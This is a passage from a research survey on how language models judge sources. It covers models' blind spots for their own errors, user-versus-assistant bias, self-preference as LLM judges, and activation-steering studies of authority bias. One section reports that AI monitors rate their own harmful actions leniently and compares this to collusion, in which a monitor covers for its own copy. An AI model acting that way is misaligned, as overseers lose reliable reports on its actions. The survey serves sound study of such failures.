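|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui traces the habit to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%.

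Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, but extra reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. This may be because the experiments used different kinds of errors. Tsui planted errors that the model had never had a chance to catch. Khullar and colleagues used patches that the model had just produced, so it had already missed any mistakes left in them and might well miss them again even with more reasoning.

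Tsui's figures for models' own natural errors are much lower. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own uncorrected mistakes when the same mistakes appeared in a user's message. These figures can't be compared directly with 64.5%, because models may lack the knowledge to correct many of the remaining errors wherever they appear. The figures are a minimum estimate of how many errors a model misses only because they are in its own turn.

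### When the user's turn and the model's turn disagree

A model may also have to choose between a fact in the user's turn and a conflicting one in its own. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which the user gives an object one colour and the assistant gives it another, then asked the model for the colour. They used numbers assigned to letters in the same way. No prior knowledge could help, and each side had the last word equally often. The score is

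$$\text{bias}=\frac{N_{\text{user}}-N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}}+N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that matched each side. It runs from −1 (always the assistant's fact) to 1 (always the user's).

Of the 52 models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the highest scores, close to 0.8, meaning they chose the user's fact about nine times out of ten. Most models trained to follow instructions favoured the user's fact, but the Claude 4 and GPT-5 models did so weakly or not at all. Reasoning models scored close to zero, as did base models, which have had no training as assistants. In 200 written traces from two reasoning models, the most common approach was to give the latest value, whoever had stated it, which produces a score of zero because the order was balanced.

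Pan and colleagues then trained two small models on several kinds of data. Training on examples of which replies people prefer increased the bias towards the user, and training on examples of step-by-step reasoning reduced it. Neither side in these conversations was right, so favouring the user is not an error in itself. A user who tells an assistant how many chairs are in a library, for example, is usually in a better position to know.

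A preference for the user's facts is compatible with leniency towards the model's own actions, because the user plays a different part in the two experiments. In Pan and colleagues' study, the user contradicts the assistant, while in Khullar and colleagues' study, the user only asks for a rating. One model can show both tendencies. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, it never changed that answer without opposing advice, but did so 39.2% of the time when a second model disagreed. After correcting for the effect of seeing its own answer, they found that its confidence fell about twice as far as Bayes' rule would justify. A monitor that rates its own work leniently when asked a neutral question might therefore give in too easily when someone objects.

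### Moving the action to a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the relevant transcript into a new context and asking for the rating there. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and can require less computation, because the software can reuse earlier results, but that format produced the bias. They also advise developers who use follow-up questions not to rely mainly on off-policy tests.

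They caution that their tasks and prompts were simple, and that they didn't test agents over long conversations or study many cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action without prompting. Even their on-policy tests were inexact because the replayed conversations lacked the hidden reasoning, which may have made the measured bias smaller than it is in practice. They compare the bias to collusion, in which a monitor deliberately covers for another copy of itself. The models they tested were very unlikely to be doing this, so a monitor's failure to report its own harmful actions isn't by itself strong evidence of a plan to deceive.

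Another experiment on reviewing in a new session had mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. Precision is the share of reported problems that were real, recall is the share of inserted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

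| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance. Song first reported a significant advantage over both, then withdrew part of the claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) also treats the comparison with a single review as unresolved.

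These results are weak evidence against the remedy, because Song inserted the errors into the finished texts, so the model was looking for mistakes it hadn't made. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias in code was weak when the judge had not produced the work. A more direct test would compare the two kinds of session on the model's own mistakes.

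## Whether models recognise and prefer their own writing when nothing is labelled

Moving a text to a new conversation removes the conversational turn that implies who wrote it, but the text still has its author's style. If a model acting as judge favours its own writing even without a label, hiding names will not make it impartial. Experiments on this question have to compare different texts, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of a text's supposed source than experiments that change only a label or a turn.

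A model acting as a judge may score its own text higher because the text is better or because it is in a style the model prefers. If style is the reason, another writer's text in the same style would score equally well. The preference depends on source only if the judge responds to something that marks the text as its own. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to rule out explanations based on quality and style.

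### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw unlabelled pairs containing one of its own summaries and chose the better one or, in a separate task, the one it had written. Quality alone can't explain their preferences. If model A's summaries were better than model B's 60% of the time and both models judged only by quality, A would prefer its own 60% of the time and B would prefer its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models. Differences in taste could still produce this result, since each model may write in the style it rates highly.

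GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own summaries from those written by the other models and by people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to raise accuracy above 90%. The trained versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

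The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these fell on the same line. This leaves room for another explanation, that something more general, such as how confidently a model chooses between any two texts, affects both measures. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the two orders.

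Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*th token a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* after reading the ones before it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

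A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. Models tend to have low perplexity on their own writing because they produced it by selecting tokens to which they gave a high probability.

The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compared answers from two models. They grouped the pairs by how much more predictable one answer was than the other, then had six open models judge them and compared their choices with people's. Four of the six reacted to predictability more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, as would be expected if familiarity fully explained the preference and authorship had no effect of its own.

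This explanation has two gaps. The researchers couldn't test it on GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight models tested, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. One open model, oasst-pythia-12b, also favoured predictable text more than people did but undervalued its own answers, which familiarity alone would not predict.

GPT-4's self-preference score is also less certain than it looks, because mistakes in the human judgments could inflate it. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 cases (42%). Wataoka and colleagues measured the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Suppose, though, that GPT-4's answer was better in every pair and people misjudged about one pair in eight. A perfect judge would then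 pick GPT-4's answer every time, agree with people in all of the first group and none of the second, and receive the maximum bias score.

### Comparing a judge with other judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated quality with a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their measure is

$$\text{bias}=\text{own win rate according to the judge}-\text{own win rate according to the panel}$$

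The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly undervalued its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B, choosing its own 52.3% of the time, while the panel chose them 54.5% of the time. Without the panel, Qwen would seem to mildly prefer its own answers, because Llama chose Qwen's only 50.0% of the time. To check the panel, the researchers asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel and the people agreed on 74 pairs and gave the larger model similar win rates (66% and 63%).

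Small models had much larger scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 percentage points when its answers were compared with Llama-3.1-70B's, while the 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of only 2.1. The researchers conclude that larger judges are less biased. However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also score high on this measure if its own answers are poor. If the panel gave the 0.5B model's answers 8% of the wins, a judge choosing at random would give them 50% and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

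The same study tested how much style contributes to the bias. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a single style, either attractive or humorous. With the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the measured preference, although rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality between the answers.

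### Comparing a judge with the right answer

When questions have verifiable answers, no panel is needed to judge them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics problems, exam questions and short programming tasks. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge that picked its own answer showed legitimate self-preference if that answer was correct and harmful self-preference if it was wrong.

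The strongest models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. For example, if its answer were correct in 96 of 100 pairs with exactly one correct answer, and it chose all 96, then choosing its own answer in 86% of the other four would add about 3.4 wrong choices, and 96 out of 99.4 is 96.6%.

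This also explains why larger models can look both less biased and more biased. Their self-preference is mostly justified when averaged over all questions, but on the few they get wrong, they favour their own answers more often than smaller models do.

A model choosing its own wrong answer is not evidence that it recognises the answer as its own. A model that computes 7 × 8 as 54 will write 54, and will later prefer any answer that gives 54. On hard questions, a judge could also be guessing, in which case it would choose its own wrong answer from a pair about half the time.

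### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for these cases. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. The competing answer stayed the same. The measure of self-preference is then

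$$\Delta=P(\text{judge picks its own inferior answer})-P(\text{judge picks another model's inferior answer})$$

If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities should be about equal. The researchers applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, using 37,448 comparisons in all. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
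|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The tiny Qwen model chose more or less at random, which supports the suspicion that its high score in *Beyond the Surface* came from poor judgment rather than favouritism. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This is a problem for the original link between recognition and preference, because the result comes from one of the collections of news articles also used to find that link.

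On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier designs would have shown, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues also found that a judge's uncertainty on a question was closely correlated across the two versions (0.85). Replacing the judge's own answer made little difference to its uncertainty, as expected if question difficulty causes most of the errors.

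Some self-preference remains, mostly in larger models, but it is hard to see in the averages because judges that undervalue their own answers offset judges that overvalue them. For mathematics, the average reduction was 98.8%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points. That figure is based on only 20 questions, but the larger Qwen models also favoured their own wrong answers on exam questions.

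Even this remainder could come from shared beliefs, since two wrong answers can contain different mistakes and the judge may be more likely to accept its own mistake as correct. To test this, the researchers kept only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. In the study with the new control, reasoning had mixed effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Reasoning may mainly help judges find the right answer, which would reduce errors of every kind without affecting favouritism.

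### A grid of writers and judges

Another way to separate authorship from quality is to have every model judge every model's writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each described every item. The same models then chose between a person's description and a model's, in both orders and without labels.

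All five models preferred text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for the models and 29% for the human judges. The product prompt asked which product to recommend, not which description was better written, so the style of the descriptions influenced the models' recommendations.

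People's choices are an imperfect standard, because a model might notice real advantages that people miss. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the human judges were research assistants, who preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers to the human ones 60% of the time. The case for bias is therefore stronger for products than for papers.

These preferences are the opposite of the label effects that Haverals and Martin measured, where models favoured whichever passage had the human label. The two findings are compatible because a "human" label can help a text even if the judge prefers the style of model-written text. In a marketplace with no authorship labels, only the style preference would remain.

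Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to ask whether each model especially favours its own writing. For writer *i* and judge *j*, the share of choices that go to the model's text is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how attractive writer *i*'s text is to every judge, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how much judge *j* favours text by models in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra share a model gives its own text. The last term is noise.

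In a full grid, γ is the mean of the diagonal, where models judge their own writing, minus the mean of the other cells. Each writer and each judge appears once on the diagonal and four times elsewhere, so the *a* and *b* terms have the same average in both places and cancel. For products, the diagonal averages 0.788 and the other cells 0.775, so γ is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain a value this large, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. For products, 29 of the 120 assignments gave a value at least as large as the real one, so p = 29/120, or 0.24. The results for all three sets of items were:

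| Items | Mean when models judge their own text | Mean when they judge another model's | γ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three combined | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The combined estimate comes from 21,828 valid choices and has a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The three sets contain 15 combinations of writer and item type. The model that wrote the text favoured it more than any other judge did in only four of them. With five judges, chance alone would produce about three.

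Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question is relevant to the company's business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the calculation.

### How small an effect the grid could detect

A statistically non-significant result is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real effect. Żatuchin simulated the experiment with different values of γ. The combined test detected a 5-percentage-point preference for a model's own text in 97% of simulations, and a 3.4-point preference in 80%. The data are therefore evidence against an average own-model preference of 5 points or more, but provide little evidence either way about one of 2 or 3 points.

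The film summaries are less conclusive. They produced the largest estimate, and the test on films alone had only a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. One judge, GPT-3.5, was also erratic. In three runs of the same comparison, it chose GPT-4's summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its invalid answers rose from 22 to 142.

The cells of the grid vary about four times as much as random sampling of individual choices would predict, so the thousands of choices in one cell share the quirks of a particular writer and judge. An analysis that counts every choice as independent evidence would have led to a different conclusion, because it finds a highly significant combined preference for models' own text. With only 25 cells per set, adding more models would improve the experiment much more than adding more choices.

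An analysis that ignored order effects could also have been misleading. In the runs that recorded position, the typical judge chose by position on about 40% of items. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 72% of comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but on 26% of the others. As a result, it seemed to favour its own text 19.5 points less than other models' text. On items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points.

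Models can also have opposite preferences that average out to near zero. According to Żatuchin's review of the literature, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

Résumé screening may be an exception. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that models preferred résumés they had generated to those by people or other models, even when content quality was controlled, according to the version of its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The reported self-preference of 68% to 88% applies to comparisons with résumés written by people. A general preference for text by models could produce that figure, so the comparisons with other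 models' résumés are better evidence of a preference for a model's own writing.

If models mostly share a preference for text written by models, using a panel of different models as judges will not remove it. Wataoka and colleagues suggest such panels as a remedy, and averaging the judges' scores should reduce any preference peculiar to one model. But when the judges share a preference, their agreement may make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

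### Why passages in a search gave a larger effect

Żatuchin found one other published grid of the same kind, with a much larger γ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models questions, each with two passages, one from Wikipedia and one that a model had written for the question. They kept only the questions for which just one of the passages led to the right answer. GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when the right answer was in its own passage, but only 18% of the time when it was in the Wikipedia passage, even though the Wikipedia passage by itself had always led GPT-4 to the right answer.

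The researchers then tested four models as both readers and writers, using questions that the Wikipedia passage answered correctly. Their score takes the share of answers that followed the model's passage, subtracts the share that followed Wikipedia, and divides the result by the sum of the two shares, as Pan and colleagues' score for user-assistant bias does with its own two shares. It runs from −1, when the reader always follows Wikipedia, to 1, when it always follows the model's passage.

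The diagonal averages 0.595 and the other cells 0.447, so the difference, γ, is 0.148. With four models there are only 24 ways to assign the readers, and the real assignment gave the highest γ (p = 1/24, or 0.04).

This γ of 0.148 can't be compared directly with the 0.019 in the other grid, because the scales differ. If a reader's answer always follows one of the two passages, each percentage point added to the share of answers that follow the model's passage raises the score by 0.02. A γ of 0.148 is then about 7 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 15. That interval overlaps with the one for Laurito and colleagues' data, so the two results don't contradict each other.

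Similarity between related models explains much of the remaining apparent preference for a model's own writing. The four readers were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, so each had one close relative. Scores averaged 0.595 for a reader's own passages, 0.555 for its relative's and 0.393 for those of the unrelated models.

Żatuchin also suggests that a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so a reader that trusts it may just be keeping its opinion. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this explains only a small part of the preference. They repeated the test using only questions on which the reader's answer without a passage differed from the answers in both passages. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, the average lead of a reader's own passages over the other model's was 0.13 before this restriction and about 0.12 after it. The questions varied between pairings of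 reader and writer, so small differences between pairings are hard to interpret.

The models generally preferred model-written passages because these used more of the question's wording and were complete, whereas the search software had cut the Wikipedia passages to a fixed length. Cutting the model-written passages in the same way lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. The models may therefore have favoured passages that were complete and easy to use, rather than model-written text as such.

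Developers who avoid self-preference by choosing a different judge can still encounter a preference for related models. Żatuchin reports that *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never let a judge score its own answers. Judges still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A developer may therefore need a judge from another company, not just another model from the same one.

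### Asking models which text is theirs

In most direct tests, models have not reliably recognised their own writing. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based their test on the security questions banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions intended to produce answers they could recognise as their own. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

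Some models were good at recognising their own answers to particular questions, sometimes with over 90% accuracy, often because an answer had an unusual opening or format. But no question worked well for more than half of the models, and models did no better with questions they had written themselves. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which was theirs, so the models seemed to be picking the best answer in both cases.

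This could also explain the earlier evidence of recognition. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models in the news summary experiment, so if it picked the best summary, it would often have picked its own. Llama 2 would have picked its rivals' summaries by the same rule, and it did fail to distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Recognition and preference would also rise and fall together, because a model would be picking the best summary in both tasks.

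*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then judged all 2,000. In one task, it said whether it had written a given text. Since it had written only one text in ten, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and fell to 72.3% on texts of about 500 words.

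In the other task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten and were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. They attributed 94% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. In their written reasoning, they often associated good writing with these well-known models. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves as the author.

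Some of these failures had little to do with the text. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not yet been released. In another, it answered "no" because, it said, it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A model with outdated information about itself, or one trained to be cautious about claiming credit, could fail this test even if it processed its own text differently from other text.

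These results don't cover every kind of recognition. Developers also test whether Claude can detect user turns written by a model, which requires telling models from people rather than one model from another. In the news summary experiment, all three models were better at telling their own summaries from people's than from other models'.

Chae and colleagues' classifier and the training of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed that texts contain information about which model wrote them. A model that can't name the author when asked may still react to that information when it rates a text, so we can't tell from its answers about authorship how its network processes its own writing.

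## Measurements and interventions inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the effects of a text's stated source in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. The network is a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a list of thousands of numbers. This list is a vector, which has a length and a direction, like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

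An activation direction is the average difference between a model's activation vectors for two kinds of prompt. To find one for a verified source, researchers run the model on several hundred questions, with and without a note crediting an answer to such a source. They average the vectors in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, so the direction mostly reflects what the note changed.

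Removing a direction *v* from an activation *h* means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

The product *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and α sets how much of that component is removed. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), then *h*·*v* is 3, and removal at α = 1 leaves (0, 4). The later layers then use the altered vector. Researchers can also add a multiple of *v* to *h*.

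A model's behaviour can show that two prompts cause the same error, but not whether they cause it through the same internal process. If removing a direction from the network's activations stops the error, the error depended on something along that direction. If adding the direction causes the error in a prompt that names no source, the direction is sufficient to cause it. Neither result proves that the direction represents authority, because a note saying that a source is verified also adds words and a confident tone, and the direction may represent those instead.

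### Separate directions for sources and users

Kumar and Chopra used this method in *Authority Bias in Language Models* to test whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are the same tendency. They computed a source direction from prompts in which a verified source endorsed the wrong answer, and a user direction from prompts in which a self-described expert user endorsed it. Their control was an assistant direction, computed as the difference between a model's default assistant persona and its role-play of other characters. They then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. The table shows how much each removal changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

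| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| GPT-OSS | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
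| OLMo-3.1 | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

If a single tendency to agree caused both errors, removing either direction should have reduced both by similar amounts. In Qwen3.5, removing each direction mainly affected the model's response to the cue that direction came from. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model agree with users slightly more often, so the removal did not simply make it more accurate. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

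The two directions are nevertheless very similar. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.90 in OLMo-3.1 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The GPT-OSS directions are less than six degrees apart, yet removing one cut deference to sources eight times as much as removing the other. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents endorsement by any speaker and that the small remainder distinguishes the speakers, but they did not isolate the shared part to test this.

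They also computed a more general authority direction by averaging the effects of right and wrong endorsements. Adding it to prompts without a source flipped 58.8% of OLMo-3.1's initially correct answers, 32.7% of GPT-OSS's, 19.0% of OLMo-2's and 16.1% of Qwen3.5's. Adding random directions changed the results by at most two percentage points.

Adding the same direction also made some models give in to users more often, as we would expect from a shared component. In five-round conversations where a user kept repeating a false assumption, it raised the share in which the model gave in from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. Some of this increase may reflect damage to the model rather than deference. In one published GPT-OSS example, the later replies became repetitive loops, and the grading rule counted any failure to reject the assumption as giving in.

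### The attribution patch

Removing a direction deletes everything along it, including whatever was there before the prompt mentioned a source, so it may disrupt more than the attribution. Kumar and Chopra therefore designed a narrower intervention, the attribution patch, which shifts the internal signal from source to user, or from user to source, without changing the prompt.

They first averaged activations over the words of the endorsement, using 800 questions. Let *s* be the average shift that a source's endorsement causes compared with a neutral prompt, and *u* the shift that a user's endorsement causes. Their average, *m*, is what the two endorsements have in common. The researchers took the difference between *s* and *u* and subtracted the part of it that lies along *m*:

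$$d=s-u-\frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

The result, *d*, contains only what distinguishes a source from a user. Scaling *d* to length one gives the patch direction *v*. Adding *v* to the words of a user's claim pushes them towards the source signal, and subtracting *v* from the words of a source's claim pushes them towards the user signal.

The researchers evaluated the patch on 512 other questions. Each prompt named the speaker and then quoted the same wrong claim. The figures below show agreement with that claim in percentage points, calculated from the probabilities of the two possible answers.

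| Model | Gap between source and user | Source's claim, pushed towards the user signal | User's claim, pushed towards the source signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The patch closed 55% to 61% of the gap without changing a word of the prompt. It worked with three wordings, at five neighbouring layers in each model, and with the endorsement either before or after the question. In Qwen3.5, patching random words instead changed agreement by about half a point at most. Compared with the removals, the patch is stronger evidence that the models process the two speakers differently, partly because the researchers set the layer and strength before the evaluation. But the patch may change more than the speaker's identity, since the prompts it came from may have differed in other ways too.

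These prompts name the speaker in ordinary words, but chat formats also mark speakers with role tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of the text more than its tag.

### Gemma-4 and OLMo-2

Gemma-4 followed a verified source's wrong answer 58.7% of the time. Removing the model's authority direction lowered the rate only to 55.8%, and doubling the strength of the removal brought it back to 58.6%. Activations extended further along the direction when the note sounded more authoritative, so the direction appears to reflect the presence of an endorsement without controlling whether the model follows it. A researcher who only measured the activations could easily have mistaken this signal for the cause of the behaviour.

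OLMo-2 failed in another way. Removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 65.9 points, but removing the assistant direction cut it by 70.1. Kumar and Chopra exclude OLMo-2 from their causal claim because the effect of the source can't be separated from a general change in the model's persona. The 70.1-point drop also conflicts with a later test, in which removing the assistant direction lowered agreement by only 0.7 points at the strongest setting, although the search covered the same layer.

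### Does one direction work for every question?

The directions described so far come from prompts that mention a source or a user. Mammen and colleagues built an expertise direction from writing style alone. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in several styles, from a professor's to a high-school student's, without saying who was speaking. One answer defines criminal intent in formal legal terms, and another begins "It's basically just a fancy way of saying". The direction is the average difference in activations between the expert and novice styles.

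Subtracting this direction restored some of the accuracy the models lost when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and adding it made low-ranking speakers more persuasive. The direction was derived from style but changed how the models responded to an explicit title, which suggests that they represent style and titles in overlapping ways. But the formal and casual answers also differ in tone and technical detail, and the paper reports no comparison with a random direction.

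Joswin and colleagues, by contrast, found that an averaged direction did not reproduce the effect of an endorsement. For each medical question, they subtracted a model's activation without a hint from its activation when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Adding this difference to the activation without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer changes that the endorsement had caused. Adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the signal is specific to each question, with no general direction for trusting a source more.

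The experiment's design may explain part of this result. The difference for a single question includes which letter the physician chose, so adding it may simply insert that letter. Averaging over questions with different letters would largely cancel this information. Any general trust signal that remained would have no endorsed answer to act on in a prompt without a hint. A second test avoids this problem by starting from prompts in which a student had endorsed the wrong answer. Adding the average difference between physician and student still had almost no effect, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

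Differences in where the researchers intervened may explain the conflict with the other two studies. Joswin and colleagues changed the final token at a late layer (layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B), where the physician's answer overtakes the correct one. Mammen and colleagues had most success in the middle layers, and Kumar and Chopra removed Qwen3.5's source direction at layer 5. A general signal about the source could exist in early layers and become tied to a particular answer later. No experiment has compared the methods on the same models, questions and layers.

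Joswin and colleagues also claim that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the network. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct letter from the activations, on prompts without hints. Its accuracy in Gemma-2-9B was above 90%, but it fell to about 5% in the late layers on questions where the physician's hint flipped the answer. Guessing would give 25%, so the probe was mostly detecting the physician's letter.

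That does not establish that the correct answer was erased. The researchers selected questions on which the model was about to give the wrong letter, so the late activations at the final token would be expected to contain that letter. The correct answer could still be represented elsewhere, or in a form that a probe trained without hints can't detect. In their diabetes example, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct values before choosing the physician's option, so at least some of the relevant knowledge remained available.

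### Attention to labels

Other researchers have measured activations without changing them. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. They took answers from professionals and GPT-4o to 150 health questions and labelled each answer as human-written or AI-generated, sometimes falsely. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the same answers as more trustworthy when they were labelled as human-written.

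To look inside, the researchers used six open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters. They divided the attention on the label by its number of tokens, did the same for the answer, and compared the two:

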